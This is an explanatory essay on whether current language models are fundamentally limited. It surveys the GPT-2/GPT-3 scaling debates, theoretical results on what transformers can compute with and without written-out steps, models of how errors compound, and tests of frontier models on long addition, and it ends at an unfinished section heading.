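# Are Current AI Systems a Fundamentally Limited Proof of Concept? Brittleness, Arithmetic Failures and the Extrapolation of Capability Trends

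## What the dispute is about

Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, write text by predicting it piece by piece. Image generators, such as DALL-E and Midjourney, make pictures from written descriptions. Both have improved fast since about 2019, but both fail at things that most people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the abilities of such systems "jagged" because the leading systems answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do, yet still fail some basic tasks. These include counting objects and reasoning about physical space, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the findings.

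Researchers disagree about what current AI systems' failures mean. Some see them as signs that the current method can produce an impressive imitation of thought but never actual thought. Others expect later models to overcome them, because earlier models failed at easier tasks that their successors could do. Much of the current argument developed between 2020 and 2022, in debates about OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

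### How the systems work

Both kinds of system are neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. The weights are learned during training, not set by hand. The network makes a prediction from an example, a procedure measures the error, and every weight then shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training a network with many layers is called deep learning. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention mechanism lets the calculation at each point in a text draw on whichever other words are most relevant there.

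A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the network gave the actual next token probability *p*, the error at that point is −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives an error of 3 bits. The loss is the average error over the whole text, and lower is better. Pretraining doesn't reward correct arithmetic as such, and predicting correct sums lowers the loss only because most sums in the training text are correct.

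In further training, people compare answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred ones more likely. Developers also set the model tasks, such as writing programs and mathematical proofs, whose results software can check and reward. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (July 2026) credits this trial and error with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. After training, the weights stay fixed. Given a user's prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the cycle repeats. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer (a chain of thought), and some call outside software such as a calculator (tool use).

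Image generators learn from pictures with captions. In a common method, developers add random noise to a picture and train a neural network to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a new caption.

Scaling a model means making the network larger and training it on more data with more compute, the amount of calculation. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute. Researchers compare what models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

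### Four claims

A proof of concept shows that something can work. It may be developed into the finished product or replaced by a different design. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied this idea to deep learning in *The New Yorker* in 2012: "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." Measurable progress leaves open whether the same approach can reach the goal, which in this dispute is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that could do roughly all the intellectual work that people do.

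People who argue about whether current AI systems are fundamentally limited tend to conflate four claims. The simplest is that current models fail at some task X. A test can settle this if the testers choose questions without searching for ones the model gets wrong, ask each question more than once, and report which model they tested. The result holds only as of the test date, because a new model could succeed at X.

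A bolder claim is that the failure shows mere pattern matching, meaning that the model answers by similarity to training examples instead of applying a rule that holds for every case. One wrong answer cannot show this, since people who know how to multiply also make mistakes. Researchers can get better evidence by changing a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the names in a word problem. If the score then drops sharply, the model is brittle. Researchers can also test the model on problems longer than any in its training data, or look inside the network for the steps of a rule.

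An even stronger claim is that no amount of scaling will fix the fault. A proof about what transformers can compute would bear on this claim, as would a test score that stays flat while model size, data and compute grow a hundredfold. Anyone making the claim also has to say what the method includes, because a claim about transformers that must answer at once is different from a claim about transformers that can write out their steps and call a calculator.

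Optimists claim that measured progress will continue to some stated level. The strength of that claim depends on how long and steady the past trend has been, on the supplies of data, chips and money, and on how what a benchmark measures relates to the level of ability people care about. This last factor is easy to forget when scores are rising.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. They can grant that a model matches patterns and suspect that people do much the same. They can also think that transformers have a hard limit and still expect machines to pass it soon by other means.

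### Two readings of GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of sentences for GPT-2 to complete. GPT-2 wrote that two trophies on a table and then another made "five trophies", that four plates with one cookie on each made 24 cookies, and that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had tested the old idea that a blank slate plus enough experience yields knowledge, and that the idea had so far failed. He called the result "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches", a line the blogger Scott Alexander later quoted in *My Bet*. Marcus favours a neurosymbolic approach, which joins neural networks to software that stores explicit statements and reasons over them by rule.

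GPT-3 followed in May 2020. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it on similar material and found similar problems. In one story, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead."

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same model, GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale not yet reached. Gwern had expected returns from scaling to diminish at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well beyond that, and its loss was still falling along the trend set by smaller models.

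Gwern also offered a reason why a larger model might stop matching patterns. A network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space it needs to encode the general procedure for addition, so early in training it takes less capacity to reduce the loss by memorising. But internet text contains far more sums than that. The network would have to keep memorising more of them, and at some point the general procedure predicts the data better and takes less space. The network may then switch to it, perhaps abruptly. This argument is about what training favours in the long run, so finding out whether a particular network has switched requires testing and inspecting it.

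A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist thought both camps had it wrong. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' case in four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss might go on falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that predicted text that well would need a large share of all human abilities.
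4. Each feasible increase in scale makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

The post accepts every step except the last. The first three steps would be true but useless if the abilities people want appear only with the final small reduction in loss, because reaching them could then take a hundred tenfold increases.

nost doubted that prompting could show whether GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. A language model learns to continue a text as its likely author would, mistakes included, so it may give a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. A larger model may also score better because it more easily infers which task the tester has in mind. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller whose weights researchers had adjusted for each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts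 revealed, or its extra size had added little to its abilities.

The post's lasting observation is that larger models go longer without a blunder, but when they make one "they fall exactly as hard". In one sample, GPT-3 reproduced the opening of a Wikipedia article on a Harry Potter film without a factual error, but went wrong as soon as it reached the plot summary, in which Dumbledore is killed and later appears in the hospital wing with no explanation. A pupil who scores 50% in a mathematics test has usually mastered half the techniques, whereas a model with the same score may fail at random, or because a question said "solve for X" instead of "find X". Scores are therefore a tolerable guide to what pupils understand, but not to what models understand. By the time the draft appeared in November 2021, its author no longer stood by all of it and had added a note that early results from BIG-bench,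 a large benchmark, showed some abilities appearing suddenly as models grew.

### From a failure to a limit

In June 2022 Alexander described the dispute as a cycle. Somebody releases an AI that does amazing things. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these need true intelligence. Within months or years a bigger model can do them, and the critics find slightly harder tasks. Alexander was writing about his bet with a reader that image generators would soon overcome their confusions. As evidence, he tried Marcus's old questions on a newer version of GPT-3, along with similar ones in case OpenAI had patched the originals. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked, and four and a half of the six that the first GPT-3 had failed.

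Some of the remaining errors looked like faults in the question. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus had counted as a failure. But native English speakers in New Jersey rarely say that they speak English. When Alexander asked instead for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

Marcus replied within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". In his view, they still had no internal account of how the world works, and took a little longer to break only because they had more word sequences to draw on. He also passed on an objection from Davis that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, and so could not have noticed any that the old model got right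 and the new one got wrong.

That objection is stronger than it may seem. If a model answers some kind of question correctly half the time, at random, and is asked the ones it failed again, it will get about half of them right without having improved. Davis found a much smaller gain across the full set of GPT-3 questions, with some answers getting worse. Marcus identified the newer GPT-3 as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback, so the score of four and a half out of six is poor evidence about the effect of size. The critics' sample was no fairer. Marcus and Davis had written their prompts to be hard, had dropped those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled sensibly, and had stated openly that the resulting counts meant nothing. Both sides accept that GPT-3 improved on GPT-2, but the scorecards reliably show little else.

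In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander disputed the inference from current failures to a fundamental limit by comparing the models' sizes with the brain's. He assumed that the human brain has 100 trillion parameters, a figure he called irresponsible. On that assumption, GPT-2 was about 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was about 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He argued that it would be odd to conclude from those two points that no model of this type could ever match a brain. Alexander also put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody thinks five-year-olds lack the machinery for reasoning.

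The brain figure can't support the argument, but the argument holds without it. A small model will fail whether or not the method has a hard limit, so its failure hardly helps to settle which is true. A failure rate that stayed the same as models grew would help a good deal, and Marcus believed he was seeing roughly that. But he proposed a bet that he and Davis could find lots of errors in GPT-4 within a day, and winning it would not have shown that the rate had stayed the same. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty.

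In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus then called the failures "evidence (not proof)" for trying alternatives. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would need a paradigm shift, meaning something beyond larger versions of existing networks, and 80% that explicit symbols would be part of it. He took Alexander's figures to be 60% and 34%. Marcus said he would be refuted if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This is a fair test of the limit claim, but nobody may ever run it because it requires a model that differs from GPT-3 only in size.

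### What level, and of what?

Later that month the psychologist Steven Pinker joined the debate, in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think the way GPT-3 works from the engineering question of whether scaling is the way to build better AI. The blunders are evidence on the scientific question, and so is the amount of training text GPT-3 needed. It needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in three years. This evidence doesn't settle the engineering question, since AI might work well without thinking like people, just as aeroplanes fly without working like birds.

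Pinker thought the engineering goal itself was confused. He defined intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no single quantity that a machine could have more of. Aaronson admitted he had no definition but offered the example of a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours, and he thought that would surely count as superintelligent, whatever the word means. Pinker answered that a thousandfold speed-up helps little when the space of possible theories grows exponentially, and that experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson thought the first objection missed the point, because the simulation would already have Einstein's knack for searching that space.

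Aaronson has the better argument on whether "far more capable than us" can mean anything. But Pinker's objection is a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates capability trends. A line on a graph reaches general intelligence only if someone has specified where general intelligence lies on the vertical axis, and the example of a simulated Einstein doesn't specify that.

### From past fixes to future ones

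Alexander's cycle is itself an extrapolation. AI systems have kept overcoming the failures critics cite, so they will overcome the next ones too. Alexander acknowledged this and compared his own reasoning to dumb pattern matching. He also recognized that developers could fix one failure after another without bringing a system any closer to intelligence. The makers of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could have done this by curing its habit of saying hello in mid-conversation and then its next silly habit.

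Marcus wrote in late 2022 that scaling is an observation, not a law of nature. He suggested it might end because the world could run short of text or computing power, or because larger models might not do better at some important task. His example of such a task was a test of implied meaning. Someone who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" answers "I wore gloves", and the model must work out that this means no. The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference.

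Aircraft speed shows how such a trend can stop. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recalls that before the Boeing 747, around 1965, years of steady gains in speed had led some people to expect commercial space travel. Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), describes how the speed record rose as several technologies each improved, hit a limit and gave way to the next, until it stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had reason to pay for something faster. Someone who correctly predicted the limits of propellers would still have been wrong, for decades, to expect the record to stop rising.

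To estimate how long a trend will last when its causes are unknown, Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which the median guess for the time remaining equals the time elapsed. If we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, and it has already lasted *t* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). Counting from 2019, that gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance of an end within two years. Counting from 2017 gives 18%. The rule is useful against people who announce a plateau every year, but its estimate depends on the start date, and it doesn't predict how high the trend will have climbed when it ends.

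According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from size alone. Continued progress is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that pure scaling is enough, and Marcus could claim some of these additions as the new ideas he had asked for. But this progress also gives no reason to expect that a limit on pure scaling would mean a long wait for further advances. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander applies the same rule of thumb to the transformer, then nine years old, and gets a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years.

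Some leaders of the companies scaling up AI now doubt that scale alone is enough. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that researchers will find a new architecture that is as big a gain as the transformer was. In July 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

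## What theory says transformers can and cannot compute

If the transformer is missing some big idea, a proof might show what it is. Theorists have tried to work out which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. No amount of training data or compute would let it solve any others.

### One pass, a fixed number of steps

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention adds to every token's list a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, but the layers run one after another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes more total calculation than a prompt of ten but goes through the same number of layers in sequence.

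This is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups *n* times. Following the swaps one by one takes *n* steps. It is faster to combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4 and so on in parallel, then combine those results in pairs, and repeat. A thousand swaps then take ten rounds and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with *n*, while the number of layers is fixed. Unless there is some cleverer shortcut, any given transformer that has to answer immediately will fail when the game is long enough.

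Theorists make this precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A complexity class groups problems by the resources they need. In the table, "polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

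| Class | What is enough to solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | A circuit of polynomial size and fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two integers |
| NC1 | A circuit of polynomial size with two-input gates, whose depth grows as log *n* | The five-cup game |
| L | An ordinary program whose working memory grows as log *n* | Checking whether two points in a network of two-way streets are connected |
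| P | An ordinary program that runs in polynomial time | Working out everything that follows from a list of if–then rules |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but nobody has proved that any class further down is larger than TC0.

The central result, proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), is that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that for a prompt of *n* tokens, each number inside the network has about log *n* bits. With 16,000 tokens that is 14 bits, enough to point to any position in the prompt but far too few to store the whole prompt. It then replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, and because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has fixed depth too. Averaging over *n* tokens needs counting gates,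 which is why the bound is TC0 and not AC0. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended the bound to precision far beyond anything practical, so more exact arithmetic doesn't avoid it.

So if TC0 is smaller than P, one pass can't work out all the consequences of an arbitrarily long list of if–then rules. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Parallel calculation makes training on huge amounts of text practical, so the property that allows scaling may also cause these limits.

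The theorem doesn't settle how much this limit matters in practice, because it covers only exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when *n* is small, and inputs that count as small can still be very long. If each round of the cup game takes two layers, a network with 60 layers has enough depth for 30 rounds, or about a billion swaps. A model that loses track after 20 swaps is therefore failing for some reason other than a lack of depth.

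### Writing out the steps

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the bound to school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. Their main task was to evaluate expressions with brackets and the four basic operations. To avoid rounding and long numbers, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7.

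They proved that if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, some expressions are too long for a transformer to evaluate reliably in one pass. Evaluating an expression takes little total work, but too much of it has to happen in sequence.

A transformer can do much more if it may write out its working. Feng and colleagues designed one with five layers that solves every such expression, and its width stays the same however long the expression is. It does one operation per line and copies the rest. Given (3 + 5) × (6 − 2) modulo 7, it writes 1 × (6 − 2), then 1 × 4, then 4. A similar four-layer design solves sets of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. The software feeds each written token back into the network, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. The number of sequential steps therefore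 grows with the length of the written working instead of being fixed by the number of layers.

How much this extends what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it writes. According to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a transformer that writes about log *n* tokens can still solve only problems in L, and the researchers found no concrete problem for which such a short chain helps. With about *n* tokens, it can follow the cup game or any other process that moves among a fixed number of states. With polynomially many, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

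In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols as it moves back and forth along a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and has no tape, so it must reconstruct what the tape would contain. It adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote then.

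The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network. But Jiang and colleagues later proved that transformers with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write (surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

The amount of computation required is a more serious reservation. For a problem that needs *n*³ steps, a model would have to write a billion tokens for an input of length 1,000, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that polynomially many passes through a large model are probably impractical. Still, their result rules out the broadest claim about what transformers cannot compute. A transformer's fixed depth restricts it when it must answer immediately, but most leading models can now write out intermediate steps first.

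### Multiplication is not forbidden

Multiplying two integers is in TC0, so these theorems don't explain why language models get long multiplications wrong, though people sometimes cite them as the explanation.

A circuit can add two numbers without working through the columns one at a time. A carry reaches a given column if the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more, and those in every column in between add up to exactly 9. The circuit can check all the possible pairs of columns at once. To multiply, it first finds all the products of single digits in parallel. It then has to add many shifted numbers together, which requires counting, and the gates of TC0 can count. There are TC0 circuits even for division and for multiplying a long list of numbers together.

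In theory, a transformer can use this method too. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with log *n* bits of precision, whose width may grow polynomially, can solve every problem in TC0. So some set of weights would let a wide enough transformer produce each digit of a product in a single pass. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited critique of transformers' reasoning, tested multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, and acknowledges that all three belong to a class that transformers can express. The carry errors that testers find in trained models must therefore have another cause, such as how the models learned.

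### The unproved assumptions

The theorem about arithmetic expressions assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. Nearly all experts believe this, but nobody had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta finished their survey in August 2026. According to the survey, it is not even known whether TC0 equals P.

AI systems have since settled many old questions in this field. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a day, as Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, recounts. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes called VP and VNP differ, which is an algebraic counterpart of the famous conjecture that P and NP differ. (NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding them takes far longer.)

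The VP result concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers by multiplying the entries in every possible selection of one from each row and column, then adding up the products. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent must grow faster than every polynomial as the grid gets larger. The permanent is also on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems that a transformer probably can't solve in one pass. But the new bound doesn't prove that it can't, because TC0 circuits work on individual bits and can use methods that addition and multiplication alone don't allow.

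None of the year's widely reported results separates TC0 from NC1 or shows that they are equal. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to resolve it soon. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. If P and NP differ, no transformer can reliably solve the hardest problems in NP with polynomially many written steps, and neither can any ordinary computer in polynomial time. A proof that they differ would still leave the question about arithmetic expressions open.

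OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, which is a reason for caution about other widely shared assumptions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports lowering his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raising it to 96% after the VP result. TC0 and NC1 probably differ, but no one has proved it, so the limits that depend on this assumption are still conditional.

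### Do errors compound?

Writing out the steps gets around the limit on depth, but each step can introduce an error. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this to argue against language models in general in talks in 2023. If each token has a probability *p* of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, then an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

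| Error rate per step | 100 steps all succeed | 1,000 steps all succeed | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is about 0.69/*p* (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so a tenfold lower error rate allows a task ten times as long. The formula implies that a model with a fixed error rate will fail at long enough tasks, but it doesn't imply that progress must stall, because it sets no limit on how far *p* can fall. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to AI agents, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of tokens.

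LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent. Errors that cluster in certain tasks lower the overall success rate less than errors spread evenly. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, and about half of 1,000-step tasks instead of almost none.

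Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the assumption on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list. They gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula for independent errors fitted the results poorly. They proposed that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the length of a task, and that the model picks a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy is

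γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rn*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions, *r* measures the noise and *q* is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the model might plausibly drift. When *q* is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rn*²)).

The resulting curve stays near 100% for longer than LeCun's and then drops more steeply. If both curves pass through 50% at the same length, LeCun's gives 71% at half that length and 25% at double it, while the simplified formula gives 94% and 16%. A model can therefore look perfectly reliable on short problems and then seem to fail suddenly on longer ones, without any change in how it works. The simplified formula fitted most of the data well but failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit when the prompt made the model follow one set procedure, so the model may have been using different methods for different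 lengths.

The other assumption, that a model never recovers from an error, matters more. Dziri and colleagues have two theoretical results on this. The first covers problems that split into *n* independent operations, each of which goes wrong with probability ε. The chance of a right answer is at most about (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is essentially LeCun's formula, with a small allowance for mistakes that cancel out.

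Their second result covers operations applied one after another, and allows for recovery. Let *s*ₙ be the probability that the result is correct after *n* steps, and *c* the largest probability of returning from a wrong result to a right one in a single step. A correct result either follows from another correct result or comes from a recovery, so

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁).

As *n* grows, the upper limit on success settles at *c*/(*c* + ε). With an error rate ε of 1%, that limit is zero without recovery (*c* = 0), 50% if *c* is 1%, and 90% if *c* is 9%.

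Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is far smaller than ε, and conclude that transformers will rapidly fail as problems grow. In their set-up, a model recovers from an error only by luck, when it applies the next operation to a wrong number and happens to get the right one. This is a fair description of a model that never checks its work. A model that rereads its working, or runs a test on its program, can have a much higher *c*, though it may also miss the same mistake twice or "correct" something that was right. Whether such a model fails rapidly as problems grow therefore depends on how well it checks, which has to be measured and can't be derived from the fact that it writes one token at a time.

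Neither proof uses any special property of transformers. Dziri and colleagues note that both apply to any method that performs well but imperfectly at each step. A clerk who gets one calculation in a hundred wrong will also probably make a mistake somewhere in a long series of them, and offices deal with this by having someone check the books.

### From possible weights to working systems

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Feng and colleagues tested this by training transformers on four tasks, including their arithmetic expressions. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on enough examples with the working written out learned to solve the problems, including longer ones than they had seen in training. These results roughly match what the theory allows. The results for multiplication are mixed. One pass is enough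 in principle, but some training methods fail badly and others succeed. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

Tools change the problem again. Raju and Netrapalli point out that language models can easily write code for all the tasks in their tests. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, before any addition. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model would get all of those products right 67% of the time. With a calculator, it only has to copy 40 digits, which it would do correctly 96% of the time at the same error rate. The model still has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication and pick out the right two numbers, and complexity theory offers little help in predicting how often it will.

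## Arithmetic tests of finished models

In theory, a transformer with the right weights can add two long numbers in a single pass. But the leading models of 2025 often got long sums wrong, and their mistakes are more informative than their scores.

### Ten thousand sums each

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested seven systems with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each system was given 10,000 sums, made from 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The systems were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and four from Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smaller Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run program code. The marking was generous, counting a reply as correct if any number in it matched the true sum.

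All six systems without code became less accurate as the numbers grew, though some did better on certain longer sums than on shorter ones. Most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The version with code stayed close to 100% accuracy because it usually wrote a few lines of Python code and reported the result. It made mistakes when it didn't use Python or miscopied the output.

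Larger models did better, but every model made many mistakes on long sums. Bie and colleagues took this to suggest that scaling alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. A single round of tests is weak evidence for that, because the models differed in many ways besides size and the tests couldn't show how their successors would do.

The wording of the request may also matter, since it discourages a model from showing its working, though reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through a problem out of sight before they reply. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, and none gave significantly better results. They also argue that an intelligent system shouldn't depend much on the wording as long as the intent is clear.

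### Shifted numbers

To add on paper, people align the numbers on the right and add column by column, carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Most of the models' wrong answers look like one of two mistakes in this procedure.

The first is misalignment, in which the answer matches a sum with one number shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number three places to the left makes it 555,555,000 and the total 555,678,456. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

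The way models read numbers helps to explain these shifts. OpenAI's software splits a number into three-digit tokens from the left, and any one or two digits left over form the last token. So 1,234,567 reaches the network as 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 is worth 4,560 there, but only 456 in 123,456. To line up two numbers, the network has to work out each token's value from the number of digits that follow it. This is simpler when the length is a multiple of three, because every token has three digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at those lengths.

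Claude Opus 4.1 appears to split numbers the same way as GPT-4o and GPT-5. For Claude and GPT-4o, the most common shift was three places, or one token. The Gemini and Gemma models seem to use one digit per token, and their most common shift was one place. In both groups, the typical error looks like a misalignment of one token in a long number.

The models that read digits one at a time made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because a 100-digit number then takes up 100 tokens instead of 34, which leaves more chances for a counting error. Tokenisation therefore affects the form and frequency of the mistakes, but it can't be the whole cause.

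### Carries that could go either way

The second slip involves carrying. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so each digit has to account for any carry from columns the model has not yet written. In 347 + 256, the units add up to 13 and send 1 to the tens, which then add up to 10 and send 1 to the hundreds. The answer is 603, but a model that misses the second carry begins with 5. In 342 + 256, the tens add up to only 9, so the answer is 598, but a model that carries anyway begins with 6. Bie and colleagues use the term "close carries" for columns that total 9 or 10, including any incoming carry.

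Close carries are common. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, which makes 19%. (With an incoming carry, the relevant pairs add up to 8 or 9, and there are also 19 of those.) A 50-digit sum therefore has about 9.5 close carries. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each one wrong 5% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It then gets the whole sum right with probability 0.95^9.5, or about 61%, falling to 38% for a 100-digit sum. This is LeCun's compounding formula with only the close carries counted as steps.

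Misalignments and close carries together account for 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. Claude's errors mostly involved carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly erred by misaligning the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

Bie and colleagues then checked whether carry errors are independent. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent and equally likely at every close carry, the probability of an unbroken run of correct carries should shrink by the same factor with each carry added to the run. The counts mostly fitted this pattern, and Gemma's fitted best, though several models did better than expected on the last close carry.

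Raju and Netrapalli, whose error model dates from January 2026, had found that the assumption of independent errors fitted their results badly. Both findings can be right. The Google test fixed the number of close carries, left out misaligned answers and measured where the first error fell. Raju and Netrapalli counted errors of every kind and measured how accuracy fell as tasks grew longer. One misalignment can ruin an entire answer, so the overall error rate need not follow the coin-toss rule even if carry errors do.

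A later experiment suggests that a model can make mistakes when digits only appear to produce a carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model on sums with chosen carry patterns. All three got at least 96.8% right when a carry ran through every column. They got between 65.6% and 73.8% right when the digits suggested a long chain of carries but didn't produce one. These sums should be no harder for someone adding column by column. However, the long-chain sums were less varied than ordinary ones, which may have made them unusually easy.

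### Slips or a missing rule

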